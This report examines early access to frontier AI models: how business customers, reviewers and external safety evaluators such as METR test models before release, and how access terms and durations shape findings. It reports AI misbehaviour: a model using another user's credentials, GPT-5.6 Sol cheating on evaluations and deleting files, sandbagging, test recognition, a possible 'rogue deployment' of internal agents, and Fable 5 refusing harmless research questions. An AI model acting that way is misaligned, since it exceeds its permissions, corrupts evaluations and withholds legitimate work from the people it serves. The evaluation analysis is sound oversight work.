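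Users of Ox Alpha were given conflicting terms about their data. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) stated that the developer kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models allowed training, while OpenCode, a programming tool that offered the same model, advertised that its unnamed supplier kept nothing. Users could not check any of this with the developer. The developer's identity might have mattered a great deal to some of them, because the US Commerce Department had put Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu AI, on a trade blacklist in January 2025 over its alleged role in modernising China's military.

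OpenRouter updated its terms about three weeks after Z.ai came forward. Its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) gives users free access in exchange for their content, which the developer may train on if the model's listing says so. OpenRouter replaces users' identities with codes and forbids developers to work out who they are. The agreement also bars users from publishing "confidential technical information" about a model's performance, without specifying whether that includes an ordinary test score. Users must not submit health or financial information, and they must promise that they have all the permissions needed to share what they submit. A company that submits a client's source code is therefore promising that it has permission to share it with a developer whose name it may not know.

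## Business customers who test a model days before launch: Claude Opus 4.6

Unlike people who used Quasar Alpha, who had to guess who made it, business customers with early access know whose model they have, and they usually test it for a particular product. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and four days later published an account of how four customers had tested it: Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers; Shopify, which makes software for online shops; and bolt.new and Lovable, which let people build apps by describing what they want. Anthropic chose the firms and wrote the account. It is good evidence of how a test period works but weaker evidence about the model, because a firm that disliked Opus 4.6 would probably not have appeared in it.

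### How a test period works

Anthropic doesn't say exactly how many days the customers had with Opus 4.6 before launch. Teams clear their calendars and start with the tests they already have. A company that builds on AI models usually keeps a set of tasks and a way of marking the answers, so that it can quickly compare a new model with its current one. Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin, described his company's set in an interview with Anthropic. One test checks whether a model can edit a file, and another whether it can find the right files for a problem a user has described. Others cover whole software engineering jobs. When a model fails at a whole job, the narrower tests can help show which part it got wrong.

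Then people try the model by hand, because a benchmark covers only the problems its makers thought to include. Lovable's engineers booked time to build apps with Opus 4.6 in sessions they call "vibe checks". Harvey brought in experienced lawyers. Shopify's engineers used the model in planning routines they had already built around Claude. Staff at bolt.new held back their first impressions to avoid biasing one another, and by the end of the first day they had filled a shared document with test apps and specific observations.

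Finally, customers tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic acknowledges that some feedback on Opus 4.6 was unfavourable, but gives no example of a complaint or of a change made in response. A few days is very little time to retrain a large model, so any changes this late are probably small, such as different default settings or a choice between candidate versions.

### What the testers found

Harvey ran Opus 4.6 on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work. The model scored 90.2 per cent, the first from Anthropic to pass 90, and got full marks on 40 per cent of tasks. In a launch-day comment reprinted in Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*, Harvey added that 84 per cent of tasks scored above 0.8. A law firm would want to know which tasks made up the other 16 per cent. Harvey called the result the highest of any Claude model, a comparison that doesn't cover other companies' models.

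Harvey (2026) gave a more useful description in its own launch-day post. On one complex research question, the model produced more than 120 citations, each tied to a passage in the source material. But when it was less certain, it tended to pad its answer with unnecessary context, a fault lawyers would notice even though it would not be visible in a single percentage.

A bolt.new developer had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to fix in five or more attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The app was sending eight searches at once to HubSpot, a customer-records service, while other queries bypassed the code that kept requests within HubSpot's limits. At Lovable, engineering lead Alexandre Pesant went back to a side project on subway maps and routes that earlier models had failed to complete. He said Opus 4.6 "went further than others", but did not say that it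 finished the project.

These trials favour the new model, because both men picked problems the old one couldn't solve, so the new one could only match or beat it. To find what the new model does worse, a firm also has to repeat tasks the old model got right, which is a good reason to run the standard benchmarks first.

Ben Lafferty, a Shopify engineer, had the model translate a large library (a collection of reusable code) from the programming language TypeScript to Ruby. It first built an adapter so that the library's existing tests would run on the new code, then translated almost everything in one go, checking its work against those tests. This is stronger evidence than an engineer's general impression, because the tests existed before the model did. Lafferty's colleague Paulo Arruda asked it to move one item to a different menu and got many extra details he hadn't requested. He was delighted,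 but another customer might have had to spend time removing them.

Some of the other testers Anthropic quoted at launch had compared models more carefully. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, ran 40 cybersecurity investigations comparing Opus 4.6 with Claude 4.5 models, and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Opus 4.6 came first in 38. ITPro reported that Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, measured a rise from 58 to 68 per cent on its own test.

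Independent results were more mixed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Opus 4.6 first on its overall index. But it found the model worse than Opus 4.5 at following instructions, avoiding made-up answers and reasoning over long texts, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Lafferty had said instruction following was "significantly improved", and Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, had praised the model's consistency with much larger bodies of information. Both may have been right about their own work, but their comments would not have prepared another company for the benchmark results.

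Customers also mostly look for usefulness, so they can miss misbehaviour. In Anthropic's own testing, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change but didn't give it the necessary credentials. It found another user's access token and used it without permission. The four customers describe nothing like this in their stories.

### What a few days are worth

Harvey announced Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic released it, but said that eligible clients in the United States and Europe would get it over the following days, and Australian clients later. Anyone could already use the model on Anthropic's website, so Harvey's clients did not get early access, but they were getting a model that lawyers had checked on legal work.

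Cognition learned more from its few days with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025, Cognition said it had been testing it extensively "over the past few days". Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) explains why the company decided it couldn't simply put the new model into Devin. Sonnet 4.5 tracked the room left in its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) but consistently underestimated it. When the model seemed to be running out of room, it took shortcuts or left work unfinished.

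Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of its prompts. It also had success with enabling a million-token context window but using only 200,000 tokens, so that the model never came near the apparent limit. The company had wondered whether the notes the model writes itself could replace some of Devin's memory system, but in tests the notes left out important details, so it kept the system. The rebuilt Devin was twice as fast as the previous version and scored 12 per cent better on Cognition's tests.

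A competitor that switched to Sonnet 4.5 on launch day without testing might have passed these faults on to its customers. But Cognition published its findings that same day, so the competitor could have copied the million-token trick within hours, leaving Cognition ahead only by the engineering time it had already put in.

Early access also helps a firm set its prices. Anthropic kept the price of Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as for Opus 4.5. But it warned that the new model often thought for longer, which could add cost and delay on simple tasks, and suggested turning the effort setting down from high to medium. If a job that used to take 15,000 output tokens now takes 20,000, its output cost rises from 37.5 cents to 50 cents. A firm that charges its own customers a fixed monthly fee needs to know this before it makes the new model its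 default.

Still, Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a five-day lead would have covered only about 7 per cent of that interval.

### Windsurf and Cursor

A firm can lose far more if a developer stops supplying it altogether. The American Bazaar reported that when Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, the programming tool Windsurf had no direct access to the new models, although its rivals Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot did. Windsurf's users could reach Claude Sonnet 4 only by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to the tool.

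In early June, Anthropic also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf stopped offering those models directly to free and trial users, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw demand away from Claude. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry". Its statement is still public as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), under the name of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf.

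Anthropic's main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude was that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company for $3 billion. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would be working with Anthropic "sustainably". Techzine (2025), which quoted that remark, noted that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as was publicly known. Both reasons are believable, but the shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

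After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Cognition bought the company in July. On 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, after a 55-day wait. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 after 130 days, so Windsurf had lacked direct access for 42 per cent of the model's time as the newest Sonnet, a much greater loss than missing a five-day preview would have been.

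Cursor faced a similar cutoff in 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it would end Cursor's contract, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November, and would supply no future models in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the announcement. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, far more than Windsurf had got.

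The market research firm IDC (2026) concluded that OpenAI had turned access to its models into "a competitive instrument", since the decision also removed a leading alternative to its own programming tool, Codex. Anthropic, meanwhile, gave Cursor more capacity. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) points out that Anthropic had by then been buying computing power for five months from SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, a competitor to Claude. Anthropic had refused to supply a company that one rival was expected to buy, but it willingly supplied Cursor after another rival bought it, possibly because it needed SpaceX's computing power.

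A business that depends on early access therefore has to consider who might acquire it, as well as the quality of its feedback. Cursor's chief executive was among the testers who praised Opus 4.6 at launch, citing long-running tasks and code review, which Claude Code is also designed to handle. Thomson Reuters was in an even more awkward position because its shares had fallen 18 per cent earlier that week, in a sell-off that many investors linked to an Anthropic product that could automate some legal work.

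### Reviewers and embargoes

Reviewers with early access usually accept an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, discloses what companies give him and on what terms. OpenAI invited him and four other developers to its headquarters about two weeks before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison says he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release. OpenAI paid the five for a couple of hours of their time, and a professional crew filmed them trying the model. On launch day he called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" in a review that opened by disclosing his two weeks of access. Willison (2025) also linked to the video and his disclosures.

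When Nvidia sent Willison a small computer to review that year, he wrote that the company had set an embargo date but had not asked for any say in the text, and that he wouldn't have agreed if it had. Such an embargo controls only when a review appears, but it still affects what the public reads, because on launch day the invited reviewers are the only outsiders who have had time to form a judgement. Willison had not tried GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI began rolling it out to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) could report OpenAI's benchmark scores and some outside results, but said he didn't have much to say about the model yet.

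Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot company called T3 Chat and makes videos about programming, was another of the five. He loved GPT-5, but many members of the public did not, and some accused him of being a shill. Browne replied that the released GPT-5 was not the same as the one he had tested. He may well have been right, because OpenAI had trouble at launch with the component that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each request. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* suggests another explanation, that taking part in OpenAI's launch made him more enthusiastic without his noticing. It also describes its writer feeling the same effect at an event. Readers can learn from a disclosure that this effect is possible, but not how large it was.

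Browne had early access again in 2026, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had initially restricted at the US government's request. He wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" when he lost access. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted him the day before public release. It also quoted Pietro Schirano, head of the software firm MagicPath, who called Sol the best model he had ever used. Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees and that independent review was limited. The newsletter mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, described the testers' posts as appearing "with the eerie coordination of an NDA being lifted".

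In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that testers feel pressure to praise the models they test, and that insider access may become an economic advantage. OpenAI benefits from the praise, so an employee had little reason to invent the claim about pressure. But it is one person's impression, and nobody has counted how often testers soften a bad review or lose their invitations after publishing one.

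At least one tester, the investor Matt Shumer, was openly critical. Before Sol's public release, he called it an amazing model but said that Anthropic's Fable 5 was "quite a bit better" on almost every task he had tried. After the release, he reported that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several complaints about deleted files, along with a lot of praise, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, and called the early hype "biased". OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so its document was a better warning on this point than most of the testers' posts.

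### Criticism in private

Testers can be more candid in private. Lafferty said the Opus 4.6 test was one of the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give, which implies that he usually has some.

An OpenAI mistake shows how valuable such feedback can be. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it days later. It admitted that the release had been "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer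 attention to the testers.

Those testers were OpenAI's own staff, but the argument for listening to them also applies to customers. People often like flattery at first, so a fault that an experienced user would catch can score well in a popularity test. After the mistake, OpenAI said it would give hands-on testing more weight in its decisions. It also planned an optional alpha phase in some cases, so interested users could comment before a release.

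Private criticism only helps if the developer is willing to act on it, and acting on a serious fault reported three days before launch would probably mean delaying the release. There is no public example of Anthropic changing Opus 4.6 because of a customer's report. Complaints may have more effect on the next model. Harvey noted that Opus 4.6 no longer began its final answers with the unneeded preamble that earlier Claude models sometimes added. A law firm would have complained about that kind of preamble, though Harvey didn't mention any complaints.

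### Whether early testers keep their lead

There is good evidence that early access can improve a product at launch, and Cognition's rebuilt Devin is the clearest case. The evidence that the advantage lasts is much weaker. Investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in May 2026, according to Turing Post. But it also bought Windsurf, raised a lot of money and sold programming agents while demand for them was soaring, so there is no way to tell how much a few days of early access to each new model contributed to its growth. Windsurf's history is also inconclusive, because although losing Claude clearly hurt its service, the company changed owners within weeks.

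Developers tend to invite firms that are already doing well, so comparing invited firms with uninvited ones would not be enough. A fairer test would compare similar firms just above and just below the cut-off for an invitation, and track their sales and customer numbers for some months after launch. Developers know which firms they considered and rejected, but haven't published those lists.

Roon's prediction about economic advantage is more plausible for long previews than for short ones. Schirano said he had been testing Sol "for months", so a competitor of MagicPath that first got the model in July would have been at least one typical release cycle behind. A competitor of Lovable had to wait only days for Opus 4.6.

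## Outside safety evaluators: how much they see, and for how long

External evaluators look for dangers that a business customer might never come across, such as an ability to plan a cyberattack. Their findings depend on which version of the model the developer gives them, what the developer tells them about it, and how many days they have to test it.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model, information and time as separate kinds of access. It divides access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator types requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see the probability the model assigned to each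 possible next word, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can also read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works.

Developers can tell evaluators about the training data, how they will set the model up for customers, their own test results and the safeguards. A developer that wants to share very little might only confirm that its own tests did not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, while a more open one might share complete internal reports. Access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

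Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the option to turn filters off | Outline of training topics and internal tests, more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities |
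| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also the methods behind internal tests and the model's settings | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out, and subtler weaknesses in safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance |

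They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for the largest jumps in ability or when the release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. No outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, though they could only judge from what companies and evaluators had published.

### How evaluators miss a dangerous ability

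A false negative is a test result that shows no dangerous ability when the model has one. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 10. It could have completed 50 more, but its safety training led it to give vague or incomplete answers on those. The model looks bad at hacking to an evaluator who sees only the answers.

A helpful-only version would complete all 60. The chain of thought might also expose the problem, if it shows the model working out an attack and then leaving out a step. If the developer has no helpful-only version to provide, the evaluator could fine-tune the model on a few solved tasks to bring out the missing skill. Activations are most useful when a model deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging) and its chain of thought does not reveal it.

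The score of 10 might fairly describe what customers would get from the model at launch. But people regularly find ways round safeguards, and anyone who did so would have a model six times as capable at hacking as the evaluation indicated.

Short tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, the chance of not seeing it in n independent attempts is:

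P(miss) = (1 − 1/1,000)^n

If a model behaves in a certain way once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts. Evaluators can use word probabilities to estimate how likely some answers are without waiting for them to appear, but these don't help with a broken test. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

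### What evaluators got in 2025 and 2026

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model rarely deceived Apollo's testers, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, which is hard to rule out in a few days. UK AISI has had much deeper access to safeguards. When it and CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, the companies told them how the filters were built, which weaknesses were already known and how the filters scored particular requests. Charnock and colleagues count this as AL2 access, so one institution can have fairly deep access to a company's filters and still get less time with a model than AL1 requires.

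When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final version and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and let it read the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in its programming tool Codex, some benchmark scores, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and reports of incidents inside the company. METR didn't publish how many days of access it had.

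This was better access than most evaluators get, but METR still couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. It usually reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

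- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- more than 270 hours if it counted as success;
- 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. Even an evaluator with excellent access to a model may therefore depend on the developer's own figures.

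METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and reported it, but said a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying because it might have learned to hide them. METR thinks testing before release can't determine whether a model has done this, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR also evaluated several Claude models in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. Anthropic supplied only a little extra information about Mythos 5, but much more about Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see its reasoning, and Anthropic also provided scores on 212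 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and earlier trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks.

METR's ten business days are about twice what Apollo had for Sonnet 4.5, but half the AL1 minimum. It is reasonable for METR to rely more on company information as its own tests become too easy, because benchmark scores and interviews can cover far more than five tasks. But METR can't check most of those scores in ten days.

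A long lead also has a drawback, since the developer can change the model after evaluators test it. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. It had tested an early snapshot and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

### Who controls the published findings

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under the same kind of agreement.

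For Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR wrote a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Neither company paid METR, but developers give it free access and usage credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The paper also lists 15 of METR's evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek's models and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, without either company's involvement. Evaluators can test public models without permission, but they need a good relationship with the developer to test a model early.

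METR had more freedom over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test models they were using internally and showed it non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but had no editorial control. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. An evaluator who sees a model only in the last week before launch can do little about this kind of risk, because the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months.

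On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

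That power over sensitive information can keep important evidence from the public. In November, METR published the results of a separate review, begun in August, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

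The review also shows what an evaluator can learn from private documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but someone who read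 only that statement would probably have assumed the speed-up was further below double.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that this kind of expert judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. She says there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can audit much. Anthropic would reply that some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but withholding them leaves outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning on the most important points. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet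 for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's open call

In December 2024, OpenAI called for safety researchers to apply for early access, with no invitation needed. As examples of the work it wanted, it cited a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, tests for scheming (an AI secretly pursuing a goal its users don't share), and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. OpenAI said the programme would not replace its formal safety testing.

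At least one team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, published its results, in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025). The researchers used an automated tool to send an early version of o3-mini 10,080 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, then checked the suspicious answers by hand and confirmed 87 as unsafe. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, three weeks after applications closed, so anyone it accepted at the deadline had very little time to test the model before release.

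The programme as a whole is much harder to judge, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people applied, whom it accepted or what they found. If the volunteers discovered anything that OpenAI's regular evaluators had missed, that would be a strong argument for repeating the call.

### What the EU code requires

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, they should give evaluators adequate access to a model, including, "as appropriate", the version with the fewest safety measures. Where relevant, evaluators should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data and past test results. The code lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for testing for most types of serious risk and most kinds of test.

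"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The code doesn't specify which standard applies to a particular model. It also lets developers consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, but sets no threshold for when those risks justify a refusal.

Best practice is an especially weak standard because the code bases it on what developers already accept as good practice. If every developer refused to let evaluators fine-tune its models, refusal could become the accepted practice. The code is firmer about time because it gives a number, but METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 did not necessarily breach it. A developer could argue that a preliminary test on five tasks needs less time than most, and the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act,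 would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, or 47 per cent of a sixty-day release cycle. A developer that finished a model and then waited for its evaluators would lose almost half the cycle, so it is likely to give them an earlier version while it keeps working on the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2.

### The growing model access gap

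Evaluators need access to a model to study it, but outside researchers may also need access to do their own work. In the summer of 2026, some AI safety researchers argued that the gap in model access could soon leave them far behind. If a developer's staff have an AI system that does months of research in days, outsiders with an older system will struggle to check the staff's work or offer useful alternatives.

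They identified five possible causes: the developer might never release its best model, might release it late, might keep its best fine-tuning methods to itself, might set safeguards that block legitimate research, or might charge too much for heavy use. They thought non-release was the greatest danger and safeguards would probably matter less. But people were already complaining that Fable 5, the public model with abilities of the same generation as Mythos 5's, refused harmless questions about training AI models, though others did similar work without trouble. By one account, even Apollo had access to Fable 5 only with its strict filters on AI research.

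To show what a delay might cost, they used forecasts from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives the speed of AI software research as a multiple of its speed without AI help:

| Date in the forecast | Developer's staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | perhaps 2 | perhaps 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
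| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In February 2029, the developer's staff would do as much research as they could do unaided in seven years. Outsiders with a three-month lag would do nine months' worth, and those with a six-month lag would do a little over three months' worth. The staff would be about 9 times as fast as the first group and 25 times as fast as the second.

Outsiders with a three-month lag are simply using what the staff had three months earlier, so all the figures come from one curve. If S(t) is the staff's speed-up at time t, then:

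staff's advantage = S(t) ÷ S(t − lag)

With a constant three-month lag, the advantage is 1.4 in June 2028, about 9 in February 2029 and 20 in May. The advantage grows because the curve gets much steeper. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI research accelerating as sharply as the forecast assumes. If the speed-up grew by only 10 per cent a quarter, outsiders three months behind would be at a 10 per cent disadvantage, which few of them would notice.

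These are forecasts, and their dates are already outdated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, moved the project's forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. That makes the problem more urgent, but it doesn't confirm multiples like 84 or 1,700. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic may not measure quite the same thing, but it is much closer to the first row of the table than to the others. The researchers who made the argument also expected the table to exaggerate the gap, because many outsiders work on policy or theory, where AI helps less than it does in software.

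### Objections to wider access

Security is the most obvious objection, since every additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

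Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use a model, and see some of its internal signals, without the model leaving the developer's servers. The developer can issue temporary accounts, log everything evaluators do, or require the most sensitive work to be done in its offices. Some safety researchers add that developers will need similar protections against their own employees anyway. The extra risk might be small if a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. This is a good answer to the fear that someone will steal the model. It is less convincing for what evaluators write down, because an organisation that has found fifty ways round a model's safeguards keeps a very dangerous record of them on its own computers.

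Developers also worry about trade secrets. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and one who works for several developers may accidentally carry ideas between them. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but they also limit what the public learns, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. Secure enclaves, protected computing systems that let outsiders run agreed tests without seeing the underlying secrets, could eventually help with both problems. They are still too slow and awkward for routine use on the largest models.

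The third objection is that outside access takes up staff time and computing power. Someone at the company has to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person, which would save some time. For outsiders who want to use a model in their own research, the main expense is computing. Those who worry about the gap think charitable funders could pay for it if developers charged no markup. But a developer short of computing power, as Anthropic said it was when it cut off Windsurf, may prefer to keep it for its own staff or its biggest customers.

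The burden of giving outsiders access depends on how many need it. Some critics of the gap want access for a long list of research groups, while others think giving it to three to five organisations would provide most of the benefit. Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale, giving an outside safety researcher the same access to models as its employees. The researcher thought such arrangements could speed up safety research and reduce conflicts of interest, and urged other developers to try them. Anthropic's communications team checked that statement before it was published.

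## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave some organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Unlike evaluators, who get early access to judge a model, these organisations were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

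Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

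Some partners had received the model several weeks earlier. The public had heard of it in March, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned a general release. Anthropic had first tried the model with an even smaller group, whose feedback he called "overwhelmingly clear".

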